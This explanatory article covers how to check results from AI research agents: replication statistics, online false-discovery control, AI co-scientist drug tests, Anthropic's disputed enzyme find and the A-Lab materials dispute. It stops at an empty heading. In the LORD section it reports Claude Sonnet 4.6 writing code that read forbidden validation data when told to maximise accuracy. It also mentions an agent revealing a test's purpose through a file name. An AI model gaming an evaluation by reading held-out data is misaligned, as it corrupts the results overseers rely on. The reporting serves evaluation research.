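That summer, a public challenge, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), invited participants to try to reproduce any paper from the conference with a coding agent and offered the first 750 $20 each in computing credit. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people submitted 6,816 records covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers as fully reproduced.

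Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers. At least some of these conflicts must come from the re-runs, since the teams were testing the same paper each time. For example, a team may have tested a claim on a smaller scale or made an error. With only one attempt per paper, a reader would not have seen the conflict and might have blamed the paper.

A failed re-run should lower confidence in a claim more when the agent running it is better at confirming true claims. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true, and an agent confirms half of all true claims and 5% of false ones. After a failed re-run, the claim is 83% likely to be true. If the agent confirmed 95% of true claims instead, the same failure would reduce the probability to 32%. Researchers can estimate an agent's success rate by testing it on results that people have already reproduced.

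Even a competent agent may have to guess how the original researchers did their analysis. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) tested agents on 14 astronomy papers, according to the Russian article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026). In one case, the study ran 12 reasonable versions of an analysis, all fixed in advance, on the same data. The versions differed in how they selected objects, which parts of the sky they excluded and how they corrected the distance measurements. Their estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

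The paper stated the necessary correction, but the agents did not recognise its importance until the comparison showed its effect. If an agent had tried only one of the other 11 versions, its result would have looked like evidence against the paper. An agent could also have tried versions until one matched the published number, but that would barely test the original reasoning. The researchers prevented this by running all 12 versions before comparing any with the published value.

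*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports a similar check on 4,452 published packages of data and code. The check flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A flag may concern a minor number in an appendix, so 78% is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. People can best use such flags to decide where to look.

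### How much a second positive result adds

A successful replication can greatly strengthen a claim that began as an unlikely idea. Suppose a research system tests 10,000 ideas, of which 1 in 100 is true. Its experiments detect 80% of the true ideas (their statistical power) and give a false positive for 5% of the others. The system will report 80 true ideas and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its positive results are true.

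Now suppose someone independently repeats all 575 positive experiments with the same power and error rate. Of the 80 true ideas, 64 pass again, and so do about 25 of the 495 false ones. An idea with two positive results is therefore true about 72% of the time.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that an idea is true start at 1 to 99. Each independent positive multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, because a true idea is 16 times as likely as a false one to produce one. Two positives give odds of 256 to 99, or a probability of 72%.

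The second factor of 16 applies only if the second experiment has an independent chance of exposing each false positive. If every false positive came from a recurring fault, such as the flaw in Sakana's evaluation program, all 495 false ideas would pass again, while some of the true ones would fail by chance. Only 64 of the 559 ideas with two positive results would be true, or about 11%. An idea with two positive results would then be slightly less likely to be true than an idea with one, although readers would probably feel more confident in it.

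Real cases are likely to lie between these extremes. The table shows the probability that an idea is true if a given share of the first false positives have a cause that recurs every time, and the rest have a new 5% chance of passing in each run:

| Share of false positives with a recurring cause | True after two positives | True after three positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 98% |
| 10% | 47% | 50% |
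| 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 100% | 11% | 9% |

A small amount of shared error removes much of the value of replication. If only one false positive in ten has a recurring cause, the second experiment raises the probability to 47% instead of 72%. A third experiment of the same kind adds just three percentage points, because the second has already removed most of the errors due to chance. A replication that avoids the recurring fault would help far more than any number of further repetitions that share it.

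### Errors that AI researchers share

In May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute applied this concern to AI research agents in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that agents may make more closely correlated errors than human researchers do, because many agents share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training process and data sources. Human teams also share methods and biases, but their members have different brains. Ten copies of one language model may all misread an ambiguous instruction or overlook the same flaw in an experiment.

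Correlated uncertainty can also turn correct results into the overconfident safety assessments that the paper warns of. If 50 studies depend on one doubtful assumption, a team that treats them as independent will be far too confident. The institute's researchers expect the problem to grow with the volume of automated research, because people will find it harder to trace which results depend on which assumptions.

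They also expect some of the shared errors to be hard to spot. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those the judges miss. Other mistakes may be unlike those a person would make. For instance, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to checking human work might not look for this.

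Researchers could measure how strongly agents' errors are correlated by giving two agents a set of claims known to be false. If each agent wrongly confirms 5% of the claims and their errors are independent, both should confirm the same claim about 0.25% of the time. If both confirm the same 2% of claims, the second agent repeats 40% of the first agent's errors. In the example above, the second positive would multiply the odds by 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 instead of 16, and an idea with two positives would be true about 24% of the time.

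Whether a replication is independent enough depends on the error it needs to catch. A second copy of the model that wrote Sakana's kernels could have exposed the false speed-ups if it had used a sound timing program, while a person who trusted the original program would have repeated the mistake. Using the same model matters most where the result depends on the model's judgement, such as how to clean the data or whether an explanation matches the evidence. For those steps, the second team should use people or a model from another developer. If the original finding might reflect a peculiarity of its dataset, the replication needs new data, regardless of who runs it.

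Models from different companies can still share errors, because they are trained on much of the same public text. Separate human teams can also share errors if they download the same faulty software. The fresh agents that Bertran and colleagues used could share the first agent's errors too, because they ran on the same model.

Changing everything at once in a replication gives the most independent test but makes a failure hard to explain, as in Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers can instead list the likely causes of a false result and design replications that each remove one or two of them. If the result holds with new data but disappears when the software changes, they know to examine the software.

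### A significance budget for a stream of claims

Replicating every positive result takes a lot of resources, so a research system also needs to limit how many false ones it reports. A fixed 5% significance threshold cannot keep the share of false positives low when most ideas tested are false. Classical corrections such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure control the false-discovery rate across a set of tests, but they require all the p-values before anyone accepts a claim, and a system that keeps generating ideas has to decide on each one as it arrives.

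Online false-discovery control treats statistical significance as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and each discovery restores some of it. The threshold for the next test therefore becomes stricter over a long run of failures and less strict for a while after a discovery. The method works because the false-discovery rate is the proportion of discoveries that are false, so a system that has made more discoveries can make a few more errors at the same rate.

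Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a research framework around one such method, called LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery). It accepts the claim in test t if the p-value is no larger than

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t − τ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- α is the target false-discovery rate, for example 5%.
- W₀ is the starting budget, which must be smaller than α.
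- γ₁, γ₂ and so on are fixed shares that add up to 1 and determine how the budget is spread over later tests.
- τ is the time of an earlier discovery, and the sum covers all earlier discoveries.

A widely used variant, LORD++, pays back slightly more. The first discovery still earns α − W₀, but each later one earns the full α. Sargsyan's framework runs the more cautious LORD. The table uses illustrative p-values from his paper, with α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005, and adds the thresholds that LORD++ would give:

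| Test | p-value | LORD threshold | LORD++ threshold | Accepted as a discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | 0.00316 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | 0.00099 | No |

The first discovery raises the threshold for the second test about ninefold. The second idea still fails, though it would have passed at a 5% threshold. The two methods differ only after the second discovery.

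Software that calculates such thresholds has long been available, but an agent can fail to use it. In Sargsyan's framework, an agent can test a hypothesis only by calling a function that also updates the budget and applies the correct threshold. The framework, rather than the agent, chooses the statistical test and loads the validation data.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With a fixed 5% threshold, 41% of the reported discoveries were false, compared with 1.1% with LORD. But LORD found 29% of the true effects, while the fixed threshold found 64%. In an average run, the fixed threshold would report about 128 true discoveries and 90 false ones, and LORD would report about 58 true ones and fewer than one false one. LORD was much stricter than its 5% target required, so a less strict method might have found more of the true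 effects.

The simulation gave every false hypothesis a valid p-value, which real research may not do. Sargsyan shows the effect of invalid p-values using agents' attempts to improve a wine classifier. His original test compared models on 30 overlapping divisions of the same data and treated the results as independent. Three of the five proposed improvements had p-values below 0.0001 and passed even LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave all five p-values above 0.1, and none passed. Sargsyan also ran the faulty kind of test where no effect existed, and it gave a false positive 37% of the time instead of 5%.

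The 30 divisions are like 30 replications by researchers who share most of their data. Counting them as independent makes weak evidence look overwhelming, and the budget cannot correct this error because it uses the p-values without checking them. It also could not correct a fault in the scoring program that made every candidate look better.

The framework tests each hypothesis on a separate part of the validation data to keep the p-values independent. This avoids adaptive reuse but leaves less data for each test, a problem that Thresholdout was designed to reduce. With enough data, the loss of statistical power can be small. In a larger example with 6,000 data points, the framework detected all three real improvements and accepted neither of the two false ones.

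Sargsyan also tested whether agents would try to read the validation data. When told to maximise validation accuracy and load any test data it could find, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that read the validation data file in every usable trial. When the operating system removed the file from the environment where the code ran, every attempt failed. The framework's main program does not yet use this stronger protection, so its other experiments relied on giving the agent's code only the permitted data.

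### Asking agents to break their own claims

A budget that counts a system's tests does not make the system run the one most likely to expose an error. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents make it easy to revise an analysis until it supports an attractive claim. The missing evidence is often an analysis that would have contradicted the claim, but nobody ran or published it. The paper proposes that agents working with existing data should mainly look for ways a claim could fail, and that people should judge the claim by how well it survives that search.

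In *Let the Abyss Stare Back*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that works this way. One component proposes a candidate and can edit only a designated part of the code. A second examines the candidate and designs tests to break it. Some tests change details that should not affect the answer, while others change the feature that should determine it, create rare conditions or combine several difficulties. A third explains why the candidate failed and suggests a small correction for the next round.

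The tests must remain valid examples of the original task, because otherwise the second component could defeat any candidate, for instance by giving an image the wrong label. A candidate passes only if it stays within limits fixed in advance on every measure of failure, so a high average cannot compensate for a serious weakness. If one candidate scores 95% on ordinary cases and 60% on the hardest valid ones, and another scores 90% and 85%, the system ranks the second higher.

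Li and colleagues used the system to search for a loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training. The system rejected candidates that a fixed test would have accepted and found one that outperformed two standard alternatives on several image benchmarks, including ImageNet. The search took place in an artificial environment, so the benchmark results are some evidence that the loss function is useful outside it.

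The system uses each failure to improve the next candidate, so these tests guide the search and cannot also certify its result. A stronger final check would be to freeze the surviving candidate and have another team, using a different model, design new tests, without sending the results back to the search.

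## Laboratory tests of biological hypotheses proposed by AI

Testing a claim that a drug kills cancer cells or that an enzyme is active requires a physical assay. In May 2026, *Nature* published two papers about AI systems that help biologists form and test hypotheses. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both groups presented only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, such as that a particular drug will work against a particular disease. Simple hypotheses suit assays because they predict something a laboratory can measure.

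### How an assay tests a claim

Suppose an AI system proposes a drug for leukaemia. To test it, a biologist first has to choose a quantity to measure, such as the share of leukaemia cells that survive three days of exposure to the drug. She grows the cells in small wells on a plastic plate, adds the drug and, three days later, adds a chemical that makes living cells glow. The brightness of each well indicates how many cells survived.

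Some wells serve as controls. Negative controls receive only the liquid that carries the drug, and they show how the cells grow without treatment. Positive controls receive a substance known to kill these cells, and they show whether the assay can detect an effect at all. The biologist then places the drug on a scale between the two:

inhibition = (negative control − drug) / (negative control − positive control)

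If the negative controls have an average brightness of 10,000 units, the positive controls 1,000 and the drug wells 4,000, the drug's inhibition is 6,000 / 9,000, or 67%. Controls also help explain a failure. If the drug does nothing while the positive control works, the drug probably has little effect at that dose. If the positive control fails too, the experiment gives no information about the drug.

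The biologist also needs repeats, and the kind of repeat matters more than the number. Using several wells on one plate reveals errors in handling the liquids, while repeating the experiment on different days with new batches of cells reveals how much the biology varies. If inhibition varies by 5 percentage points between wells and by 15 points between days, the standard error is about 15 points with either 3 or 100 wells on one day, but about 9 points with one well on each of three days. A laboratory that counts 100 wells as 100 independent experiments makes the same mistake as Sargsyan's faulty test, which treated 30 overlapping divisions of one dataset as independent.

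A dose-response test measures the effect at several concentrations. Its usual summary is the IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum inhibition. When a drug can kill nearly all the cells, their survival at concentration c often follows a curve of this form:

survival = 1 / (1 + (c / IC50)^h)

The exponent h determines how steep the curve is. With h = 1 and an IC50 of 100 nanomolar (nM, a unit of concentration), 91% of the cells survive at 10 nM, 50% at 100 nM and 9% at 1,000 nM. A smooth curve is stronger evidence than a single effective dose, because a contaminated well can produce one odd result but is unlikely to produce a graded series.

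Even a good dose-response curve does not show that a drug would help patients. Almost any substance kills cells at a high enough concentration, so a useful drug has to work at a concentration that is safe in the blood and spares healthy cells. In a patient, the liver may also break the drug down before it reaches the cancer, or the cancer may become resistant. The assay can certify that a drug reduces the survival of particular cells under particular conditions. Clinical trials are needed to determine whether it helps patients, and most drugs that enter those trials never reach the market.

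### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist, the subject of one of the *Nature* papers, starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Several agents built on the language model Gemini 2.0 propose, criticise and rewrite hypotheses. According to PsyPost, one agent improves the highest-ranked ideas by combining concepts, and another collects the criticism for the other agents to use.

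In the tournament that sets the Elo ratings, language models compare hypotheses in pairs, sometimes after a simulated debate. If two hypotheses have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two hypotheses both rated 1,200 have an expected score of 50% against each other. A hypothesis rated 1,400 has an expected score of 76% against one rated 1,200. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the result is unexpected. If at most 32 points can move, the hypothesis rated 1,400 gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

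Because the hypotheses exchange points, one will rank first even if all are false. The rating measures how often the judging models choose a hypothesis, and they may choose a clearly written one with a familiar mechanism over one that is strange but true. More debates reduce the random error in a rating but not this bias.

Google's researchers tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers. The ratings were informative, since higher-rated answers were more often correct, but even the top-rated answer was correct only 78.4% of the time. The researchers also reported that ratings rose as the system spent more computing time on a problem. This shows that the judges preferred the later hypotheses but does not establish that those hypotheses were more often true.

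He and colleagues point out that Elo ratings can organise a search only if they predict which hypotheses will later prove correct and worth testing. A laboratory that tests only the top-rated hypotheses cannot tell whether the ratings do this, because low-rated ones might have done just as well. Testing a few low-rated hypotheses too would be a cheap way to measure what the tournament contributes.

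He and colleagues also argue that separating the search from the final check makes failures easier to diagnose. If every candidate fails, the ranking may have been uninformative, the search may have missed the good ideas, or the final check may have been faulty. In a laboratory, a positive control directly tests whether the final check was faulty.

### Leukaemia drugs

Google's researchers used the co-scientist to look for drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Doctors already use most of the candidates for other diseases, which saves much of the early work on safety. Cancer specialists chose five candidates from a longer ranked list, and a laboratory tested them on leukaemia cells. Three reduced the cells' survival: binimetinib, a melanoma drug; pacritinib, a drug for a bone-marrow disease; and cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug. Binimetinib had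 an IC50 as low as 7 nM.

The laboratory also tested three suggested compounds that had no earlier evidence of activity against this leukaemia. One, the experimental compound KIRA6, had an IC50 of 13 nM in one leukaemia cell line but several hundred nM in two others. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate the compound's potency against the disease in general.

A result in cells is weak evidence that a drug will be a useful treatment. The finding that cerivastatin reduces the survival of leukaemia cells, for example, may be correct and still be of little use to patients, because the drug caused fatal muscle damage and its manufacturer withdrew it from sale in 2001. Nature Asia reports that Google's researchers say the suggested treatments, which include combinations of drugs, would need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

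Whether three successes out of five is impressive depends on how often other drugs would pass the same test. If one in three drugs that specialists might reasonably choose would inhibit these cells, there is a 21% chance that at least three of five would pass by luck. If only one in 20 would, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Some cancer drugs are toxic to many kinds of cell, so the higher rate could be realistic. Testing comparison drugs that people had chosen without the system, on the same plates, would show which rate is closer.

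Readers can calculate how many successes to expect by chance only if the report includes the failures. If a laboratory tests 100 useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it should expect about five apparent successes. If it publishes only those five, readers will see a perfect record and be unable to work out that luck explains it. Reporting the failures also saves other laboratories from repeating them.

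Google presents the co-scientist as a tool for researchers, and Ars Technica notes that they regularly use their own judgement to direct it. The specialists who chose drugs from the system's list may have removed implausible ones, favoured those they already knew or noticed practical problems that the ranking had missed. The success rate therefore reflects the work of both the specialists and the system. To separate their contributions, a laboratory could test three groups of drugs in the same assay: the system's top five without human selection, the specialists' choices from the system's list and the specialists' choices without the system.

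### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, which causes more than 1.4 million deaths a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, used the co-scientist to look for existing drugs that might slow or reverse the scarring.

His group tested the drugs in organoids, small clusters of human cells that reproduce some of the structure of an organ. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* describes how the researchers grew liver organoids with several cell types in tiny wells and photographed them repeatedly. Software analysed the images for scarring and toxicity. Measuring toxicity is essential because dead cells do not make scar tissue, so a poison could look like a treatment if the assay measured only scarring.

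The co-scientist proposed three kinds of drug that act on epigenetic regulation, the chemical control of which genes a cell uses. Peltz also chose two targets from the literature. Drugs for two of the co-scientist's three targets reduced scarring without significant toxicity, but drugs for Peltz's two targets did not work.

This comparison is too small to show that the system chooses better than an expert. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five targets, there would have been a 30% chance that both were the system's choices. The finding about the drugs is stronger because it rests on measurements of the organoids rather than on a count of five targets.

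One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use against a form of lymphoma. Published accounts report that it reduced one measure of the scarring response by 91% compared with untreated cells. That figure doesn't show how much of a patient's scarring the drug would remove or how many patients it would help. Organoids have no blood circulation, and a drug that prevents scarring over several days may not remove the scars that many patients have developed over years. An animal study is the usual next step, but the paper's abstract describes the available animal models of liver fibrosis as poor, so it is harder than in many diseases to learn whether a laboratory result will hold in patients.

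The researchers also investigated whether the co-scientist could help direct the drug experiments. This could be useful, but a system that helps choose both the hypothesis and its test may choose a test the hypothesis is likely to pass. People can guard against this by fixing the measurements and the standard for success before the system makes its proposals.

### An unpublished result as a hidden test

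The co-scientist's third test concerned bacterial evolution, and the experiment was done before the co-scientist proposed its hypothesis. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that carries its DNA and, often, a tail that attaches to a bacterium. These pieces of DNA build their own shells but no tails. The researchers wanted to know how identical pieces had spread to distantly related species, since most phages can infect only a few kinds of bacteria.

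Their experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from different phages. Each tail fits different bacteria, so the same piece of DNA can enter many species. Before publishing this, the researchers gave the co-scientist the question and some background. Two days later, it returned several hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched their unpublished answer.

An unpublished result makes a good hidden test because the answer cannot be in the model's training data unless it has leaked. It also has an advantage over a simulated world because the answer is a fact about nature. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether the system could have read his files, and the company said it could not.

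Earlier papers already contained part of the answer. In 2023, the same group showed in a paper that these pieces of DNA steal tails from phages, and the researchers gave that paper to the system with the question. That left the co-scientist to infer that the tails could come from phages of different species, which would explain how the DNA had spread so widely. Penadés has said that the elements of the answer were all in the literature but scattered among different papers.

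This makes the test easier, though not trivial. Suppose a well-informed biologist could think of ten reasonable explanations before reading the 2023 paper but only three afterwards. If the system picked at random from those three, its first choice would be right one time in three rather than one in ten. Researchers could measure the difficulty directly by giving the same material to phage biologists who did not know the result, and to a language model without the tournament.

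A single case also cannot give a success rate. If many laboratories tried the system on their unpublished results and only those with a match reported it, the published cases would make the system look much better than it is. A stronger test would be to collect unpublished findings from many laboratories, seal and date the answers, and publish every result. People who do not know which hypothesis the system ranked first should judge whether any hypothesis matches the answer, because a researcher who knows the answer can easily read it into a vague proposal.

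The match between the co-scientist's answer and the Imperial group's finding is evidence only about the system. The evidence for the biological claim comes from the group's experiments, and it would be just as strong if the co-scientist had given the wrong answer.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool, as an unusual series of repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's agents had found a series of repeats in viruses.

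In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe agents that searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In bacteria, they explain, the gene for such an enzyme often lies next to genes for a partner protein and for RNA molecules that cells make at the same time. Unfamiliar DNA beside the gene can therefore be a sign of an unfamiliar system. An ordinary program can search for features listed in advance, and the researchers wanted to know whether agents would also notice unlisted ones.

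Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes a search in which about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases over 21 hours. They identified about 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed these to 20 and wrote detailed reports on those. One agent noticed repeats while reading raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

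Anthropic named the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptase". It consists of a gene for the enzyme, a gene for a partner protein of unknown function, and an array of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. It occurs mainly in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes.

Although this system was chosen from 200,000 enzymes, the array is unlikely to be a coincidence, because unrelated DNA would hardly ever form a long series of similar units. But copying errors often create repeats in DNA, and in a search this large, some repeats will lie next to an interesting gene without having anything to do with it. Better evidence of a connection is that the gene occurs with both the array and the partner gene across a whole family of these enzymes. To judge how good the agents are at finding new systems, readers would also need to know what happened to the other 19 candidates.

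### What the laboratory work shows

Two more experiments provide evidence on whether cells use the array. In 2022, other scientists infected bacteria with a phage called SA1 and recorded the RNA at several stages. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that those scientists had not studied ART, but that their data contained many small RNA molecules from the repeats. Anthropic's scientists put the array into *E. coli* and also found small RNAs from it.

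| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences of phages | The enzyme gene, the partner gene and the array occur together | Whether the three parts work together |
| RNA data from the 2022 infection | Infected bacteria make many small RNAs from the array | What these RNAs do |
| Array placed in *E. coli* | Bacteria can make the RNAs without the rest of the phage | Whether the enzyme uses them |

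Nobody has yet shown that the ART enzyme is active. Biochemists could test this by mixing the purified enzyme with RNA from the array and the building blocks of DNA, then looking for new DNA. A well-studied reverse transcriptase would be the positive control, and a version of the ART enzyme with a disabled active site would be the negative control. To learn what the system does for the phage, they could delete the system, see how infection changes and check that restoring it reverses the change.

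Showing that the system is a gene-editing tool would take still more evidence, including a demonstration that it can alter DNA at a chosen place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote on the day of the announcement that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who called the results interesting but said that they did not demonstrate gene editing or show exactly what was happening. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own news release. Both judgements can be right, because a pattern can deserve more experiments before anyone knows what it does. A version of Anthropic's page modified in late October still described the function as unknown.

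### The Copenhagen group's claim

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, along with a stretch of DNA beside it that contained no protein-coding genes. According to the article, the new contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with the partner gene and propose that the three parts form a family of systems.

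Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already made this connection. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, gives his account. Mestre came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, then worked briefly as a consultant for a company that filed a patent in 2023 on reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found. In Copenhagen, he and his colleagues later studied the systems, which they called "jumbotrons", but had not yet published their findings.

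The group had also used Claude regularly for three years. Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons, and his colleagues had uploaded further details. He says they identified the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They had also analysed the same 2022 infection data and shared that analysis with Claude.

*The New York Times* reviewed messages, figures and records of the group's conversations with Claude, which seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in the research. The bioengineer Seth Shipman, of the Gladstone Institutes, said he and others had discussed the systems with Mestre for years. There is therefore good evidence that the group was working on these systems well before the announcement.

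Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system. It also said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre has not accused the company of taking his work deliberately and says he could not prove it. He told CNN that either information about his work had somehow entered the model's training or, more plausibly in his view, the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

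### Novelty and independence

The two sides use different standards of novelty. Anthropic's statement is about published work, and nobody has pointed to an earlier paper that describes all three parts of ART as one system. Mestre's claim is about what scientists already knew. If his account is right, Anthropic may have been the first to publish the system but not the first to discover it. An agent that searches the literature can establish only that a finding is new to the literature, because it cannot see other laboratories' unpublished work. Mathematicians raised a similar concern about a result from OpenAI that same month.

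A finding does not have to be new to be true. Anyone can look for the repeats in public databases, regardless of who noticed them first. Other laboratories can also repeat Anthropic's *E. coli* experiment, whether or not the idea behind it was original.

The two groups' agreement adds little evidence about the biology, even if neither group influenced the other, because both relied on the 2022 infection data and any fault in those data would affect both. A second analysis of the same measurements is closer to a reproduction than a replication. The experiment in *E. coli* is the only published evidence that goes beyond those data, and it tests only whether bacteria can make the RNAs.

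Independence matters much more for the claim that AI agents can discover such systems unaided. If the agents received no help from Mestre's work, directly or indirectly, the Copenhagen finding served as an accidental hidden test, much like the Imperial group's unpublished result, and the agents passed. If they did receive help, the match is little evidence of what they could find alone. In the earlier example, an independent positive result multiplied the odds of a claim by 16, but a result copied from the first would leave the odds unchanged.

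Anthropic's denial, if accurate, rules out the most troubling route, but others remain possible. Patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing, so the 2023 application could have been in a model's training data or found by an agent searching the literature, although nobody has shown that it described the repeats. The 2021 paper was also public and had already drawn attention to the right enzyme and the DNA beside it.

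Human direction may also have influenced the result. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction, but The Irish Times reports that they supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases and did not describe their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six people who wrote the report were senior molecular biologists. They could have guided the search through their choice of enzyme family and examples without mentioning repeats. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed by the agents' independence, because they had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data.

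Yoon and colleagues offer evidence that the agent found the pattern by looking at the DNA. Session records show it examining the sequence directly and recognising the repeats as unusual. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably did not just recite a finding from memory. Prior knowledge of these phages could still have made the model more inclined to examine them closely, since it would have used the same signals to recognise the repeats in that case too.

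Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing the prompts, the five examples and the complete logs, and by letting outsiders search the training data for the patent and for descriptions of jumbotrons. It could also ask the model, without database access, what lies beside the reverse transcriptase genes of jumbo phages. A correct answer would suggest that the model had learned this in training, but a wrong one would not rule that out. The best test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training data predate Mestre's work, but such a model would be much less capable, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

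Because of the dispute, Mestre is moving his projects from Claude to other companies' models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to think twice before giving unpublished results to such tools. Laboratories that want to use their own findings as hidden tests have the same reason for caution, since it is harder to present a result as secret once someone has pasted it into a chatbot, whatever the company does with the text.

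## Robot-made materials and the dispute over what was made

The dispute over a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was about what the laboratory had made, unlike the later dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, in which nobody doubted that the DNA repeats exist. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that their laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 computer-predicted compounds it attempted in 17 days. They have since reduced the number made to 36 and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

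### From prediction to powder

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. Its researchers calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of its electrons. If no combination of other compounds made from the same elements has a lower energy, the crystal should be stable. Szymanski and colleagues selected crystals that the database listed as theoretical and that were stable or nearly so, and checked them against predictions from Google DeepMind. They removed any composition that appeared in two collections of earlier experiments, along with compounds that would react with air. A-Lab then worked on each target in five steps:

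1. **Recipe.** Models trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature, based on how chemists had made similar materials.
2. **Furnace.** Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. **Measurement.** An X-ray machine scanned the powder for eight minutes.
4. **Identification.** A neural network proposed which compounds the sample contained, and a second program estimated how much of each was present.
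5. **Next attempt.** If the target made up less than half of the sample, a planning program used the reactions seen so far to choose another recipe.

A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target, and only 30% of them produced the target. The furnace and the X-ray machine make this a physical assay. But A-Lab used the software's reading of the X-ray data both to guide the search and to judge whether it had succeeded. If the software wrongly found the target in 5% of failed attempts, independently each time, then after six attempts A-Lab would have reported success for 26% of the targets it had never made.

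### How researchers read a diffraction pattern

The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers. When X-rays of wavelength λ reflect from layers a distance d apart, they reinforce one another at an angle θ that satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ

The machine records the intensity of the reflected X-rays across a range of angles, which researchers report as 2θ. The positions of the peaks show the distances between layers of atoms. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

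A powder's pattern does not give its structure directly. Researchers assume a structure, calculate the pattern it would produce and adjust details such as the layer spacing and the amount of each compound until the two patterns match. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. A common measure of the mismatch is

R_wp = √(Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ²)

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise measurements. A low value means that the assumed structure reproduces the data, but a different structure may reproduce them equally well. A less symmetrical structure also has more adjustable parameters, so it can fit better without being correct.

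A-Lab's refinement program learned by trial and error to reduce R_wp in as few steps as possible. According to their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. A-Lab then used it on targets that together contained 33 elements.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

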